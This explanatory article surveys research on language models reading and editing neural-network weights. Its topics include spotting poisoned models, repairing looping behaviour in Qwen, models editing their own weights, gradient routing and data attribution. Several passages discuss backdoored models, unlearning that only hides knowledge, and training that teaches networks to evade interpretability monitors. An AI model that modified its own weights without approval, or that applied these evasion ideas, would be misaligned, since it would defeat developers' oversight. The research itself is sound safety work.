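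*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's technical companion to Cammarata's essay, likewise reports that people can describe neurons concisely and predict when they will fire. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, disagrees about how much these findings show. He thinks Cammarata defines too loosely what counts as a single meaning, and that knowing some of what a neuron does can't guarantee a complete understanding of it, because neurons may have further effects in combination.

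The connections between neurons may also be harder to read than the neurons. A note in the Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of interpretability papers, examined the effective strength of connections between parts of a trained language model. Helpful and harmful connections appeared at every strength, so a reader who looked only at the strongest would miss important ones.

Most of this new evidence comes from running networks on large amounts of text and recording when each neuron fires. It is therefore stronger evidence against the general view that networks are hopelessly tangled than for the claim that anyone can read weights alone. But a language model in charge of a training run could also run the network, so it would not need to do the harder task of working from weights alone.

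### What models miss in larger networks

Goworek and colleagues gave Astra two language models with 190 million parameters and asked which one an attacker had poisoned. The poisoned model wrote gibberish whenever a trigger word appeared. Astra could open the weight files but couldn't run code.

| Which model is the bad one? | Astra's correct answers |
|---|---|
| Poisoned throughout training | 10 of 10 |
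| Poisoned by later fine-tuning | 7 of 10 |
| Adapter that makes a model lie or run scams | 23 of 32 |
| Adapter with a hidden trigger | 13 of 32, then 17 of 32 with more reasoning |

Random guessing would be right half the time, so only the first and third results are clearly better than chance. Even then, Astra never described the malicious behaviour. In the model poisoned throughout training, it found that the embeddings of some rare tokens had changed and identified those tokens as the trigger, but they were probably traces of the gibberish. For the model poisoned later, it usually answered, wrongly, that training had taught the model to stop writing early.

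At this size, an agent can read only a sample of the weights as text, since 190 million weights would fill about 500 million tokens even in Kundu's most compact format. It would have to rely on code that returns summaries, as in GradReason and OPAL, and its choice of what to summarize would limit what it could learn about the weights.

Comparing neurons gives more detail. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) matches each neuron of a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original, which helped auditors find hidden behaviours. Shone and Dunlap also studied models that developers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the training methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. The training had lowered test scores as intended, and nobody could have told from the scores alone that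 the knowledge was still there.

WeightBench includes five tasks that depend on predicting what a change could achieve. A language model may fail at mathematics because it keeps repeating itself, which an edit might fix, or because it never learned the mathematics, which a small edit can't fix. The agent has to tell which from the weights. The three Claude models scored between 0.49 and 0.50, about the same as guessing, and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.26.

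The premise is only partly right, and network size matters a great deal. Single weights have no fixed meaning, even in the six-weight network, but this matters little because a reader can interpret groups of weights together. The claim that no one can tell what a network does from its weights is false for networks with tens of thousands of weights, though current models usually recover only part of what a trained one does. At a few hundred million weights, they can sometimes pick out a suspicious model or a particular attention head. No one has demonstrated anything comparable for the largest models, and Oxford University's Fazl Barez, quoted in Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains*, thinks a comprehensive understanding of frontier models is still a long way off.

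The claim about predicting changes has held up best. No experiment so far has shown that a model can reliably predict, from a trained language model's weights alone, how an edit will affect behaviour across many inputs. But an agent that can test its edits doesn't have to predict all their effects, so it may be able to improve a network it only partly understands.

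## Whether language models can edit weights without gradients

The MIT team that had GPT-6 Astra identify small networks also had it improve a working language model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, without gradients. Astra rewrote a tiny fraction of the weights, and Qwen's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. This result is the strongest evidence against the usual argument for leaving parameter changes to arithmetic, because a language model chose the changes and they worked. How far the result generalizes depends on what was wrong with Qwen and whether similar edits help networks without that fault.

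### The repair of Qwen

According to *«Как редактирование генов для нейронных сетей»* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, Astra accessed Qwen's weights through a Python environment and analysed Qwen's answers to practice problems. The problems came from the training sets of MATH and GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems. Astra could run Qwen on batches of these problems in up to 50 rounds of forward passes.

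Qwen writes out its reasoning before it answers, and it often got stuck repeating itself. On MATH-500, 93% of its answers reached the limit of 32,768 tokens. Astra traced the repetition to one direction in the outputs of layers 15 and 19. In each layer, it removed that direction from 64 columns of a matrix with 1,024 rows. This changed $2 \times 64 \times 1{,}024 = 131{,}072$ weights, or 0.016% of the model.

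| Qwen3.5-0.8B | MATH-500 | GSM8K | IFEval | MATH-500 answers at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 7.9% | 13.8% | 21.0% | 93.0% |
| Edited, 10 rounds | 12.3% | 25.7% | 49.0% | 87.2% |
| Edited, 25 rounds | 14.1% | 25.1% | 39.9% | 86.4% |
| Edited, 50 rounds | 48.1% | 67.1% | 62.3% | 33.1% |

IFEval tests instruction following, which Astra's practice problems didn't cover. The smaller budgets left most of the loops in place, but the MIT team ran each budget only once, so chance may explain part of the difference.

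### How removing a direction can stop a loop

For each token, Qwen keeps a list of 1,024 numbers called the hidden state, and every layer adds its output to the list. A direction is a particular pattern across those numbers, and later layers can respond to how much of the pattern is present. Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, write this kind of edit as

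$$W' = W - \alpha\, u u^\top W,$$

where $W$ is the matrix that produces a layer's output, $u$ is the direction (scaled to length 1), and $\alpha$ is the fraction to remove.

Suppose the hidden state had only two numbers, a layer's output was $(5, 0)$, and $u$ was $(0.6, 0.8)$. The output contains $5 \times 0.6 + 0 \times 0.8 = 3$ units of $u$. Removing all of it subtracts $3u = (1.8, 2.4)$ and leaves $(3.2, -2.4)$, which has no component along $u$. Any part of the output at right angles to $u$ stays the same.

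If the pattern makes later layers favour repeating the last sentence, removing some of it lowers the chance of another repetition. Even a small reduction can matter, because a loop reaches the limit only after many repetitions. A 33-token sentence would have to appear about 1,000 times. If Qwen had a 0.1% chance of leaving the loop at each repetition, about 37% of loops would reach the limit, compared with fewer than one in 20,000 if the chance were 1%. Real loops are less regular, since a sentence often becomes more likely the more it has already appeared.

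### Removing an obstacle and adding a skill

When Kundu tested the unedited Qwen on MATH-500, it scored 6.7% because it finished only that share of its answers, all of them correct. Qwen could already solve many more of the problems, but the loops stopped it from finishing.

An edit can therefore raise a score either by removing an obstacle to a skill the network already has or by adding a skill it lacks. The MIT team tried to tell these apart by giving Astra a second model, Gemma 3 270M, which rarely loops. Gemma's MATH-500 score started at 6.8% and never rose above 7.7% under any of four budgets. Its mistakes were ordinary errors in arithmetic and algebra, with no single cause that Astra could remove.

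The MIT team drew the same distinction, as Oksanen notes in *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026). They called their results very early and wrote that editing had removed an obstacle that hid an ability but could not add a missing one. But one model without the fault is weak evidence for a general limit, and Gemma may be too small to do mathematics well with any weights.

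### The same repair with Claude

Kundu gave Claude Opus 5.5 the same task with budgets of 10, 25 and 50 rounds, with 64 practice problems per round. Kundu didn't mention loops or Astra's solution in the instructions. Opus also received summaries of Qwen's internal activity, which Astra may not have had.

| Qwen3.5-0.8B | MATH-500 | GSM8K | IFEval | MATH-500 answers at the limit | Weights changed |
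|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 6.7% | 11.6% | 22.2% | 93.3% | 0 |
| Opus, 10 rounds | 51.4% | 67.4% | 48.9% | 39.1% | 18.5 million |
| Opus, 25 rounds | 55.2% | 64.8% | 43.6% | 28.8% | 8,192 |
| Opus, 50 rounds | 58.1% | 68.2% | 54.2% | 32.7% | 6,144 |
| Temperature change only | 20.9% | 39.4% | 52.2% | 79.0% | 1,024 |

Opus did better than Astra on MATH-500 with a much cruder fix. Nearly all of Qwen's loops repeated a sentence beginning with "Wait". In the 50-round run, Opus lowered the scores of four versions of "Wait", raised the score of the token that ends the reasoning, and shrank the scores of all tokens by about a third.

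Shrinking all the scores is equivalent to raising the sampling temperature. A language model gives each possible next token a score $z$ and picks it with a probability proportional to $e^{z/T}$, where $T$ is the temperature. Kundu ran Qwen at a temperature of 0.6, so multiplying every score by 0.68 raised the effective temperature to about 0.88. Higher temperatures make the output more random, which helps break up exact repetition. Shrinking the scores also strengthened a penalty on tokens that had already appeared.

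On its own, this part of the edit accounts for 28% of the gain on MATH-500, about half of the gain on GSM8K and nearly all of the gain on IFEval (last row of the table). The changes to "Wait" and the end-of-reasoning token account for the rest. A user could probably get much of that without editing weights too, since sampling software often lets users adjust the scores of individual tokens.

On Gemma, Opus's edit changed the MATH-500 score from 9.2% to 8.3%, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. Two language models repaired Qwen in quite different ways but neither could improve Gemma, which suggests that Qwen's fault was unusually easy to fix. Oksanen also describes a repair by Salloum and Ali, who used an optimization method with no language model in it. They based the method on Astra's published logs, and it beat Astra's repair with fewer forward passes.

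### Searching or understanding

If many different edits can break the loops, an editor might find one by trial and error. *Self-WSP* (Ling, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, edit itself. The model read some of its weights and proposed a change, and a separate program kept the change if the edited model solved more practice problems. The edited model then proposed the next change.

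The best of these self-edited models raised the GSM8K score from 11.8% to 62.2% and the MATH-500 score from 7.0% to 32.2%. One model reached 24.2% on MATH-500 after changing only 16 numbers, which control how quickly the first layer discards earlier text. Ordinary runs did much worse. The runs that the researchers had picked before the search gained an average of 24.7 points on GSM8K and 7.7 points on MATH-500.

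Qwen's edits and explanations showed little understanding of why any of this worked. When the weights were listed in layer order, 62% of its edits went to the first layer on the list. Many of the numbers it wrote were averages or other statistics it had just read. Its explanation for its best GSM8K edit from the original weights described undoing a multiplication by −1.9795, but the edit multiplied by that number again. Its explanation for another edit was a sentence about the price of a chair, copied from a practice answer.

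Ling and colleagues then replaced Qwen's proposals with random ones. Random search did as well as self-editing on GSM8K, where its best model scored 32.8%, against 31.9% for self-editing under the same setup. On MATH-500, random search found no improvement with the same budget, while self-editing reached 17.3%. The researchers didn't try random search with the layer-ordered list, which produced the highest self-editing scores.

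Luck is a much less likely explanation for Astra's best edit. Ling and colleagues tested 352 single random edits, and the best scored 14.0% on MATH-500. Astra's edit, which removed a direction, scored 49.5% in the same evaluation. The MIT team also published a simpler edit that set 256 columns in layer 15 to zero, but it scored only 13.8%. Astra computed the successful direction from Qwen's internal activity, and the random search could not have produced such an edit. Astra still needed many tests, but it used its measurements to choose them.

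### A 27-billion-parameter model that edited itself

Fan and colleagues looked for the same ability in a larger open model, Qwen3.5-27B. The model could read its weights and hidden states, run Python code, and test edits on practice problems in up to 20 rounds of forward passes. The system blocked gradients. It also rejected changes to the output layer or the last normalization layer, and edits that only rescaled a whole matrix, so the model couldn't use the temperature shortcut that Opus had found.

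In one session, the model found that 80.5% of its practice answers ran out of tokens, while 96% of the finished ones were correct. It tried removing a direction from a late layer, but its tests showed that this made results worse. It then compared the average layer 8 hidden state of 20 finished answers with that of 20 unfinished ones, and removed 5% of the difference from that layer's outputs. On 490 unseen problems, its accuracy rose from 57.2% to 58.3%.

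The researchers then added a final check on reserved practice problems, after which the model could submit its edit or withdraw it. In the first eight sessions with this check, it submitted three edits and withdrew five. The best edit raised accuracy on the 490 problems from 57.2% to 63.8%, and another reached 61.3%. Each submitted edit scored higher than the one before, a pattern Fan and colleagues emphasize. However, every session started from the original weights, so the gains didn't build on each other, and three unrelated edits would come out in ascending order by chance one time in six.

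The best edit, also a simple one, raised one setting by 0.5 in every linear-attention layer (a kind of layer that keeps a running summary of earlier text). Fewer answers then ran out of tokens, so the largest gain came from reducing the same kind of failure as in the 0.8-billion-parameter model.

To test diagnosis separately, Fan and colleagues damaged a copy of the model by overwriting eight rows of one matrix in layer 30 with strong noise, which reduced the copy's accuracy to zero. They told the undamaged model only that some values in the copy were corrupt. The model found that the largest weight in that matrix was 1,397 times the typical one, and capped extreme values there and in 19 other matrices. Accuracy recovered to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% before the damage. The copy regained 83% of its original accuracy on six sets of image problems, which the model hadn't used in making the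 repair.

This is good evidence that the model can find a fault and write a fix, though a short script that looked for extreme weights would have found this fault too. The model also changed more than it needed to, since capping the damaged matrix alone would have restored accuracy to 55.0%.

Smaller versions failed at both tasks. The 2-billion-parameter model made no edits, and most of its code didn't run. The 4-billion-parameter model added random noise to its own weights, scored zero in its tests, and eventually withdrew its edits. The 9-billion-parameter model submitted an edit that cut its accuracy from 47.5% to zero.

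Fan and colleagues conclude that the ability to edit weights without gradients emerges with scale. Yet Ling and colleagues got large gains from a model with only 0.8 billion parameters. Their system restricted edits to a fixed format and selected which ones to keep, whereas Fan and colleagues left the coding, the testing and most of the decisions to the model. The larger models in Fan and colleagues' study probably did better because they were better at running experiments and acting on the results, but it's hard to be sure because each small model had only one session on its own weights.

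### Edits compared with fine-tuning

None of these experiments compares an edit with what gradients could have done from the same information. *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (Skianis and Likas, 2026) makes this comparison on six simple tasks, such as giving a word's opposite, translating a word into French, or adding 7 to a number. Each editor received the weights of Qwen2.5-0.5B and 16 examples of a task, and could run the model 50 times. The aim was to make the model do the task with no examples in its prompt.

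| Method | Accuracy, finished runs | Accuracy, all runs | Weights changed (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 examples in the prompt | 89.3% | 89.3% | 0 |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 86.5% | 86.5% | 494 million |
| LoRA | 87.9% | 87.9% | 22 million |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 88.5% | 89.7% | 8,512 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90.4% | 80.5% | 4.4 million |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 93.0% | 87.6% | 374,080 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 92.6% | 92.6% | 545,664 |

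The editors roughly matched fine-tuning, but they had the advantage of already knowing the tasks, and they often wrote extra examples, some of which also appeared in the hidden test. When Skianis and Likas limited the editors to the 16 examples, Gemini scored 85.8% and Astra 81.0%, compared with 86.5% to 88.2% for the gradient methods. Fable scored 79.5% in a smaller version of this test.

The unedited model scored close to zero on these tasks, usually because it copied its input. With 16 examples in the prompt, it scored 89.3%, so it already had most of the ability. In most runs, the editors measured how the examples changed the hidden state and wrote that change, $v$, into the weights. The most compact edits did this with a few neurons, each of which compares the hidden state with a pattern for the prompt's format. A full match adds $v$, while a match of strength 0.1 adds only about 1%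 of it, so these edits barely affect ordinary text.

A person can read such an edit and see what it is for, which is rarely true of a fine-tuned model. Skianis and Likas are referring to this when they conclude that weight-space programming "adds legibility, not accuracy". They applied only the readable part of 47 such edits, and it kept at least 90% of the accuracy in 37 of them.

The edits were brittle, however. Rewording the prompt as a question and answer cut accuracy with Fable's edits to 13%, compared with 48% for a small update found with gradients and 89% with the examples in the prompt. Telling Astra that its edit would be tested on four wordings raised average accuracy across them from 32% to 78%, but lowered accuracy on the original wording from 93% to 84%.

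On a few tasks, the editors improved accuracy more than prompting with examples could. With 16 examples in the prompt, Qwen2.5-7B named the last letter of a word correctly 68.5% of the time. Gemini's edit raised this to 99.3%, compared with 77.5% for LoRA. Gemini had worked out the answer for every token in the vocabulary from its spelling and written the answers into the weights. This edit seems to have added a skill, and it is an exception to the conclusion about accuracy.

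Adding such skills could damage the edited model. In one test without labelled examples, Gemini wrote a circuit that added 7 to unseen numbers with 100% accuracy. The same edit raised the model's perplexity on ordinary text from about 17 to 752,686, meaning it could no longer predict language. None of the 44 edits that changed fewer than 100,000 weights raised perplexity by more than 5%, but 5 of the 14 that changed more than 10 million did.

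*WeightCode* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2026) makes a stronger claim about new skills. Its editor writes a program that computes new weights from a network's existing weights and some knowledge of a task. The paper reports that these edits added new abilities in language, navigation and image recognition while preserving existing ones. Rerunning a program on an independently trained network also worked, but copying the weight changes to that network did not, probably because equivalent networks can have differently arranged weights.

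### Networks written from nothing

A network whose weights are all zero has no existing ability for an edit to bring out, so anything it can do after editing must come from the editor. The MIT team gave Astra the rules and source code of simple video games and had it write the networks without any data, training or test games. For comparison, they trained networks with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method that uses gradients.

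| Game | Astra's network | PPO, 100 million steps | PPO, 500 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 517.4 | 15.8 | 25.3 |
| Seaquest | 53.1 | 5.6 | 88.9 |
| Asterix | 53.2 | 25.8 | 55.2 |

Astra beat the shorter PPO training on all three games, but beat the longer training only on Breakout. The networks clearly gained new skills.

Kundu's versions with Opus show where such skills come from. In CartPole, a cart has to move left and right to balance a pole. Opus's best-known design used only six nonzero numbers out of 4,610 and computed

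$$s = 1.0\,x + 1.7\,\dot{x} + 19\,\theta + 3.5\,\dot{\theta},$$

where $x$ is the cart's position, $\theta$ is the pole's angle, and the dots mark their speeds. The network pushes the cart one way when $s$ is positive and the other way when it is negative. This is a textbook controller, and it got the maximum score of 500.

Every network that Opus wrote without feedback in these control tasks followed a known method, and it did badly where it had no good method to follow. In Acrobot, where the goal is to swing a two-part arm above a line, its two finished networks scored −172.8 and −283.5, while PPO scored −90.8 after only 100,000 steps. After five rounds of test episodes, Opus raised its score to −84.8, mostly by correcting the direction of the push, which it had backwards.

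The repairs of small game-playing networks were similar. One policy for driving a car up a hill always pushed right and never reached the top. All five of Opus's edits raised its success rate to at least 99.9%, but by adding a known rule, "push in the direction you are moving", and overriding the trained neurons. An edit can therefore add a skill that the editor can state as a short rule.

The largest network written this way plays Go on a 9-by-9 board. Astra's network beat two small PPO networks without any test games. After 50 rounds of testing, it also beat a PPO network of its own size that had learned from 20 million games. Opus wrote a Go network with 1.48 million weights, at most 2% of them nonzero. Its neurons check for particular situations, such as an enemy group with only one free point left, and later layers add up the value of each move. Without any testing, the network won 85%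 to 94% of its games against three opponents. These opponents were weak, since a simple program without a neural network won 42% of its games against the strongest of them.

Oksanen, of the Technical University of Munich, tested the method on a real tractor. The network that steered it along a path had 253 weights and had learned on a simulated vehicle that responded faster to steering. Astra and Claude Fable each adapted the network with 25 simulated tests, and each also wrote a working controller starting with all weights at zero. An evolution strategy with the same number of tests found no working controller from that start. All the language models' controllers steered the real tractor without human intervention, with errors similar to those of a classic steering rule.

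Gradient descent produced a more accurate controller but used far more simulation. Oksanen treats the language model as the controller's designer and gradient descent as the method that tunes every weight, and finds that the language models' designs are good starting points for gradient descent. This division of labour fits the other results, because a designer needs to know roughly how a task should work. That is possible for steering or Go tactics, but not for everything a language model learns in pretraining.

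### Size, time and approval

Astra is almost certainly far larger than the 0.8-billion-parameter model it repaired, and none of the experiments edited a model on the scale of Astra or Opus. Fan and colleagues' work on self-editing partly answers this objection, because their editor was the same size as its target. But larger targets also caused new problems. When Gemini edited models with 7 and 14 billion parameters for Skianis and Likas, some of its edits changed billions of weights. One unfinished edit raised a 14-billion-parameter model's perplexity from 4.8 to more than 10,000.

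Each edit also took a long time. Astra's successful session with Qwen lasted about 20.3 hours, according to the Russian business magazine Инк. At Trinity Large's pace, that is enough time for roughly 3,600 training steps. Opus's 10-round run took 1.8 hours. Testing took up most of that time, since a batch of 64 practice problems took eight to ten minutes.

Fan and colleagues reply that an edit needs only forward passes, so it can run on the same equipment that serves the model, and that it adds no computation to later answers. Their best sessions took a few hours on a single GPU. That is reasonable for repairing a finished model, but too long for every update in a training run, where later updates might also undo an earlier edit. All the language-model edits here changed networks that had finished training.

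An edit that raises the score on the target task can still do harm. In Skianis and Likas's experiments, Gemini's edits lowered the model's accuracy on other tasks by an average of 13 points, and two of the edits that interfered had changed only 4,478 weights. Fan and colleagues ask that every model produced by self-editing be evaluated for safety as well as for the task, and that a person approve it before it is used.

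## Choosing which parts of a gradient to apply

A language model that edits weights has to supply the whole change. It could instead let backpropagation compute the gradient and then choose which parts to apply. This is still direct control, but it is easier, because the model only has to judge what the network is about to learn from the data.

### Removing one direction

The simplest way to leave out part of a gradient is projection, the same operation with which Astra removed a direction from some of Qwen's weights. If $g$ is the gradient and $v$ is the direction to remove, the optimizer receives

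$$g' = g - \frac{g \cdot v}{v \cdot v}\,v,$$

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results.

The two-parameter network from earlier predicts 6 when the correct answer is 5, and its gradient for $a = 1$ and $b = 3$ is $(12, 4)$. Let $v = (1, 1)$, the direction in which both parameters rise together. Then $g \cdot v = 16$ and $v \cdot v = 2$, so

$$g' = (12, 4) - 8 \times (1, 1) = (4, -4).$$

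With a learning rate of 0.01, $a$ falls to 0.96 and $b$ rises to 3.04. Their sum is still 4, so the filter has worked.

Removing $v$ does not stop the network from learning to predict 5, if that was the goal. The prediction drops to 5.84 after this one step, and within about 20 more it is almost exactly 5, with $a$ near 0.775 and $b$ near 3.225. A prediction of 5 still minimises the loss, and the parameters can reach it without moving along $v$, so the sum $a + b$ never changes. Projection can block an outcome only if the parameters cannot reach it without moving along the removed direction, and a network with billions of parameters has a great many ways to reach an outcome.

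### Giving the parts a meaning

A language model can choose between parts of a gradient only if the parts have names. The parts usually come from a sparse autoencoder, an interpretability tool that rewrites a network's hidden state as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. A language model can label a feature, for example as "pirate speech", by reading passages in which the feature is active, although researchers disagree about how cleanly features match single concepts.

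In February 2026, Goodfire proposed using such labels to steer training. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* calls this "intentional design" and gives the example of a text in which someone does basic maths while talking like a pirate. Training on many such texts would make a model better at maths and also make it talk like a pirate. To see what a text would teach, Goodfire calculates a score for each feature $k$:

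$$s_k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} a_{k,t}\,(f_k \cdot g_t).$$

Here $f_k$ is the feature's direction, $a_{k,t}$ is how active it is at token $t$, $g_t$ is the gradient with respect to the hidden state at that token, and $T$ is the number of tokens. The sign of the score shows whether the text would strengthen or weaken the feature, and the size shows by how much. In the example, the affected features include maths and pirate speech, but also encouraging language and transitions that begin with "So".

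Ordinary training applies all of these changes together. Goodfire wants a language model with a constitution (a written statement of values) to look at every input and decide which changes to keep.

Doing this for every example would take a lot of computation in pretraining. If a model with 100 billion active parameters read 2,000 tokens of labels and scores for each of the 16,384 sequences in a Trinity Large batch, judging the batch would take about $6.6 \times 10^{18}$ operations, equal to around 60% of the computation in the training step itself. Having the language model judge each feature once and using ordinary code to apply its judgments would take much less computation.

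Goodfire expects most of the early benefit in post-training, the later stages that turn a pretrained model into an assistant. By then, most of the model's features have formed. Features can still change meaning during training, which would make their labels out of date. They can also be too narrow. In *Don't Fight Backprop*, a March 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Goodfire's chief scientist, Tom McGrath, explains that a change meant to hold on every day of the week achieves little if it adjusts only the feature for Monday.

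### Changing what the data calls for

Goodfire itself warns that projecting out the pirate features fails. The text still contains pirate words, so giving those words a higher probability still lowers the loss, and every new batch pushes the network in that direction. McGrath calls this fighting backpropagation and says that if someone removes the pirate part of the gradient halfway through the network, later layers learn to produce pirate speech instead.

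His alternative is to change what the loss rewards. In the two-parameter network, this could mean adding −1 to the output during training. The prediction is then already 5, so the loss and gradient are zero and $a$ and $b$ don't change. When the −1 is removed after training, the network predicts 6 again.

Preventative steering applies the same idea to language models. During training, developers add a direction for an unwanted trait to the hidden state, which reduces the pressure on the weights to produce the trait themselves. Inoculation prompting uses an instruction instead. If the training tasks have flaws that a model can exploit for reward, developers tell the model in the prompt that exploiting them is fine. The model may still exploit them, but it doesn't also learn to ignore its instructions. McGrath objects that inoculation prompting uses the same prompt for all the data, whatever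 each example would teach. He wants to use the feature scores to decide when to intervene.

These methods change the conditions under which backpropagation computes a gradient, rather than selecting parts of the finished gradient. They therefore give a language model only indirect control, even if the model makes a separate decision for every example.

Goodfire also reports methods for modifying the gradient itself that training has not circumvented so far. But the essay gives no measurements for them, and in the interview McGrath cited commercial and safety reasons for not publishing everything.

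The experiment Goodfire has described in most detail used internal features as a reward. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma 3 12B to deal with facts it had made up. A probe, a small classifier that reads a network's internal activity, flagged claims that were probably false. The model then had to keep, retract or correct each flagged claim, and two other probes scored the retractions and corrections. During training, these reward probes read the activity of a frozen copy of the original model, so the model being trained couldn't raise its score merely by rearranging its own activity.

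With the whole system running, the model made 58% fewer false claims. Only 10 of those 58 points came from the trained model making fewer mistakes on its own. Inserting corrections into an answer while the model was still writing it made the rest of the answer more accurate, which accounted for 35 points, and the corrections themselves accounted for 13. Without inserted corrections, the trained model made about as many factual claims per answer as before (63.4 against 63.6), so it hadn't reduced its mistakes simply by making fewer claims.

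The reward was also much cheaper than having Gemini 2.5 Pro check the claims with web searches. Scoring the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000. The experiment is good evidence that a network's internal features can supply a useful reward, but it doesn't test whether anyone can apply the maths part of a gradient without the pirate part.

### Sending gradients to chosen parameters

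Another approach lets the network learn the unwanted material, but only in parameters that developers can delete later. In the small network, they could add a third parameter $c$, starting at 0, so that $p = abx + c$, and apply the whole update to $c$. Training lowers $c$ to −1, which brings the prediction to 5 and leaves $a$ and $b$ unchanged. Deleting $c$ restores the prediction of 6. The loss is the same as in the failed projection, but training can now reduce it easily by changing $c$.

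*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced this method for neural networks in general. The method multiplies the gradient at chosen points in the network by a mask that depends on the data. A mask value of 1 lets the gradient through and 0 blocks it, while the forward pass stays the same.

Researchers trained a 303-million-parameter language model and, wherever the next word was "California", let the gradient through only one of the hidden state's dimensions in layers 6 to 18. After training, the words most closely aligned with that dimension included "Oregon", "Colorado" and "Texas" as well as "California", although the researchers had restricted the gradient only for "California". They call this absorption. Once the chosen part of the network learns something useful about a topic, it also helps predict related text that nobody labelled. That leaves less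 error for the rest of the network to correct, so the rest learns less about the topic.

Absorption also helped when a reward was wrong. Cloud and colleagues trained an agent to walk to a diamond and avoid a ghost, but the reward distinguished the two only in some episodes. With ordinary training, the agent learned to avoid the ghost in those episodes and to seek out a nearby ghost in the others. The researchers then routed the labelled diamond and ghost episodes to separate modules and used only the diamond module after training. With labels available 5% of the time, this worked about as well as the other methods did with six times as many labels.

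The separation was much less clean in a language model with 0.7 billion parameters. Deleting the region for virology raised the loss by 1.69 on text related to bioweapons but by 1.94 on ordinary web text, and the model needed further training to recover.

Later versions do less damage. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia and reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 neurons in each layer for biology. For articles labeled as biology, they computed the full gradient, then set it to zero outside the reserved parameters. After training, they set the reserved parameters to zero. The method wasted the equivalent of 5% or 6% of the training computation.

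To test whether the knowledge was really gone, they fine-tuned the model on biology until it did as well as a model trained normally on all of Wikipedia.

| How the researchers removed biology | Biology text needed to relearn it |
|---|---|
| Unlearning after training (RMU) | 13 million tokens |
| Leaving out biology articles | 85 million tokens |
| Leaving out biology, medicine, chemistry and environment articles | 92 million tokens |
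| Gradient masking | 92 million tokens |

Masking is most useful when labels are missing. In a separate test with English and Spanish stories, the researchers left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled. Outside the reserved parameters, the network learned only as much Spanish from them as it would have from 965,000 tokens in ordinary training. The proportion that leaked fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

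Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to models of up to 5 billion parameters. They added separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, so a developer could switch each subject on or off for different users. One training run roughly replaced five runs on differently filtered data.

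When only half of the training data had labels, a model with its modules switched off predicted text on the removed subjects as well as an ordinary model does after 60% of its training. A model trained on filtered data did as well as an ordinary model does after 85%. When all the data had labels, though, filtering and LoRA adapters did about as well as routing. The researchers haven't tested whether the separation survives post-training, and they ran the 2-billion and 5-billion-parameter models only once each.

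A language model could help with these methods by labelling documents or single words, which is far easier than interpreting a gradient. But the methods control where a network stores what it learns from a piece of text. They don't separate the different things it learns from a single word, and in the pirate text the network may learn both the maths and the accent from the same word.

Some researchers oppose unwanted learning more directly, by adding a gradient that pushes the other way. *DETER* (2026) does this to suppress medical knowledge during pretraining. The paper warns that a large enough model might satisfy both gradients, keeping the knowledge while appearing to lack it, so it recommends also filtering medical text out of the ordinary training data. In its largest test, a model trained on filtered data relearned the subject from 100,000 tokens of medical papers. Adding the opposing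 gradient raised this to 2.09 million tokens, a big improvement but still a tiny amount of text.

### Tracing an update to its examples

Instead of dividing an example's gradient, a lab can find out which examples are responsible for a behaviour. Let $B$ be a score for the behaviour, such as how likely a chat model is to praise a bad business plan, and let $g_i$ be the gradient from example $i$. A small step of plain gradient descent on that example changes the score by about

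$$\Delta B \approx -\eta\,(\nabla B \cdot g_i),$$

where $\nabla B$ is the gradient of $B$ with respect to the parameters. If the result is positive, the example encourages the behaviour.

Calculating this for a large dataset is slow, so recent methods compare patterns of internal activity instead. In *In-the-Wild Model Organisms*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) studied the open model OLMo 2, which had started to comply with some dangerous requests that came with harmless formatting instructions after it was trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. They ranked the training pairs by how closely their activity matched the change in behaviour. Retraining the model without the highest-ranked pairs reduced the behaviour by 63%, and retraining it with the preferred and rejected answers in those pairs swapped reduced it by 78%. Xiao and Aranguri found that the method worked better than either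 comparing gradients or having a language model judge the data, and cost less than a tenth as much as either.

*Concept Influence* (2026) reports a similar success with Qwen2.5-7B. Fine-tuning on the safest-looking 5% of a conversation dataset improved instruction following as much as fine-tuning on the full dataset, and led to less harmful output.

The results are worse for general traits. *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* reports tests of probes, activity-based methods and a language model that read each document. Removing the examples these methods identified as causes of broad behaviours often helped less than removing examples at random. This is probably because nearly every example contributes a little to a trait such as tone, whereas a narrow quirk can come from a small set of bad examples.

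Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, from June 2026, describes how to predict, before training starts, which behaviours a preference dataset will strengthen or weaken, and how to trace those changes to the data responsible. A developer, or a language model working for one, could then change the dataset instead of the gradients.

### Whether training on interpretability tools ruins them

Many AI safety researchers want to use interpretability tools to check finished models for deception and other hidden problems. They worry that a network trained to pass a tool's checks will learn to evade them, so the tool will miss these problems in the finished model. Critics call this kind of training "the most forbidden technique".

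In the small network, for example, someone who monitored only $a + b$ would have seen no change while the prediction fell from 6 to 5.

In the online discussion *Goodfire and training on interpretability*, one participant suggests that choosing parts of a gradient is structurally different from penalizing bad thoughts. A penalty rewards a network for having the same thoughts in a form the detector misses, whereas selection only determines which changes to the network are made. Another participant replies that this difference would matter only if someone could correctly interpret every part, because otherwise the pressure moves into the parts nobody has understood.

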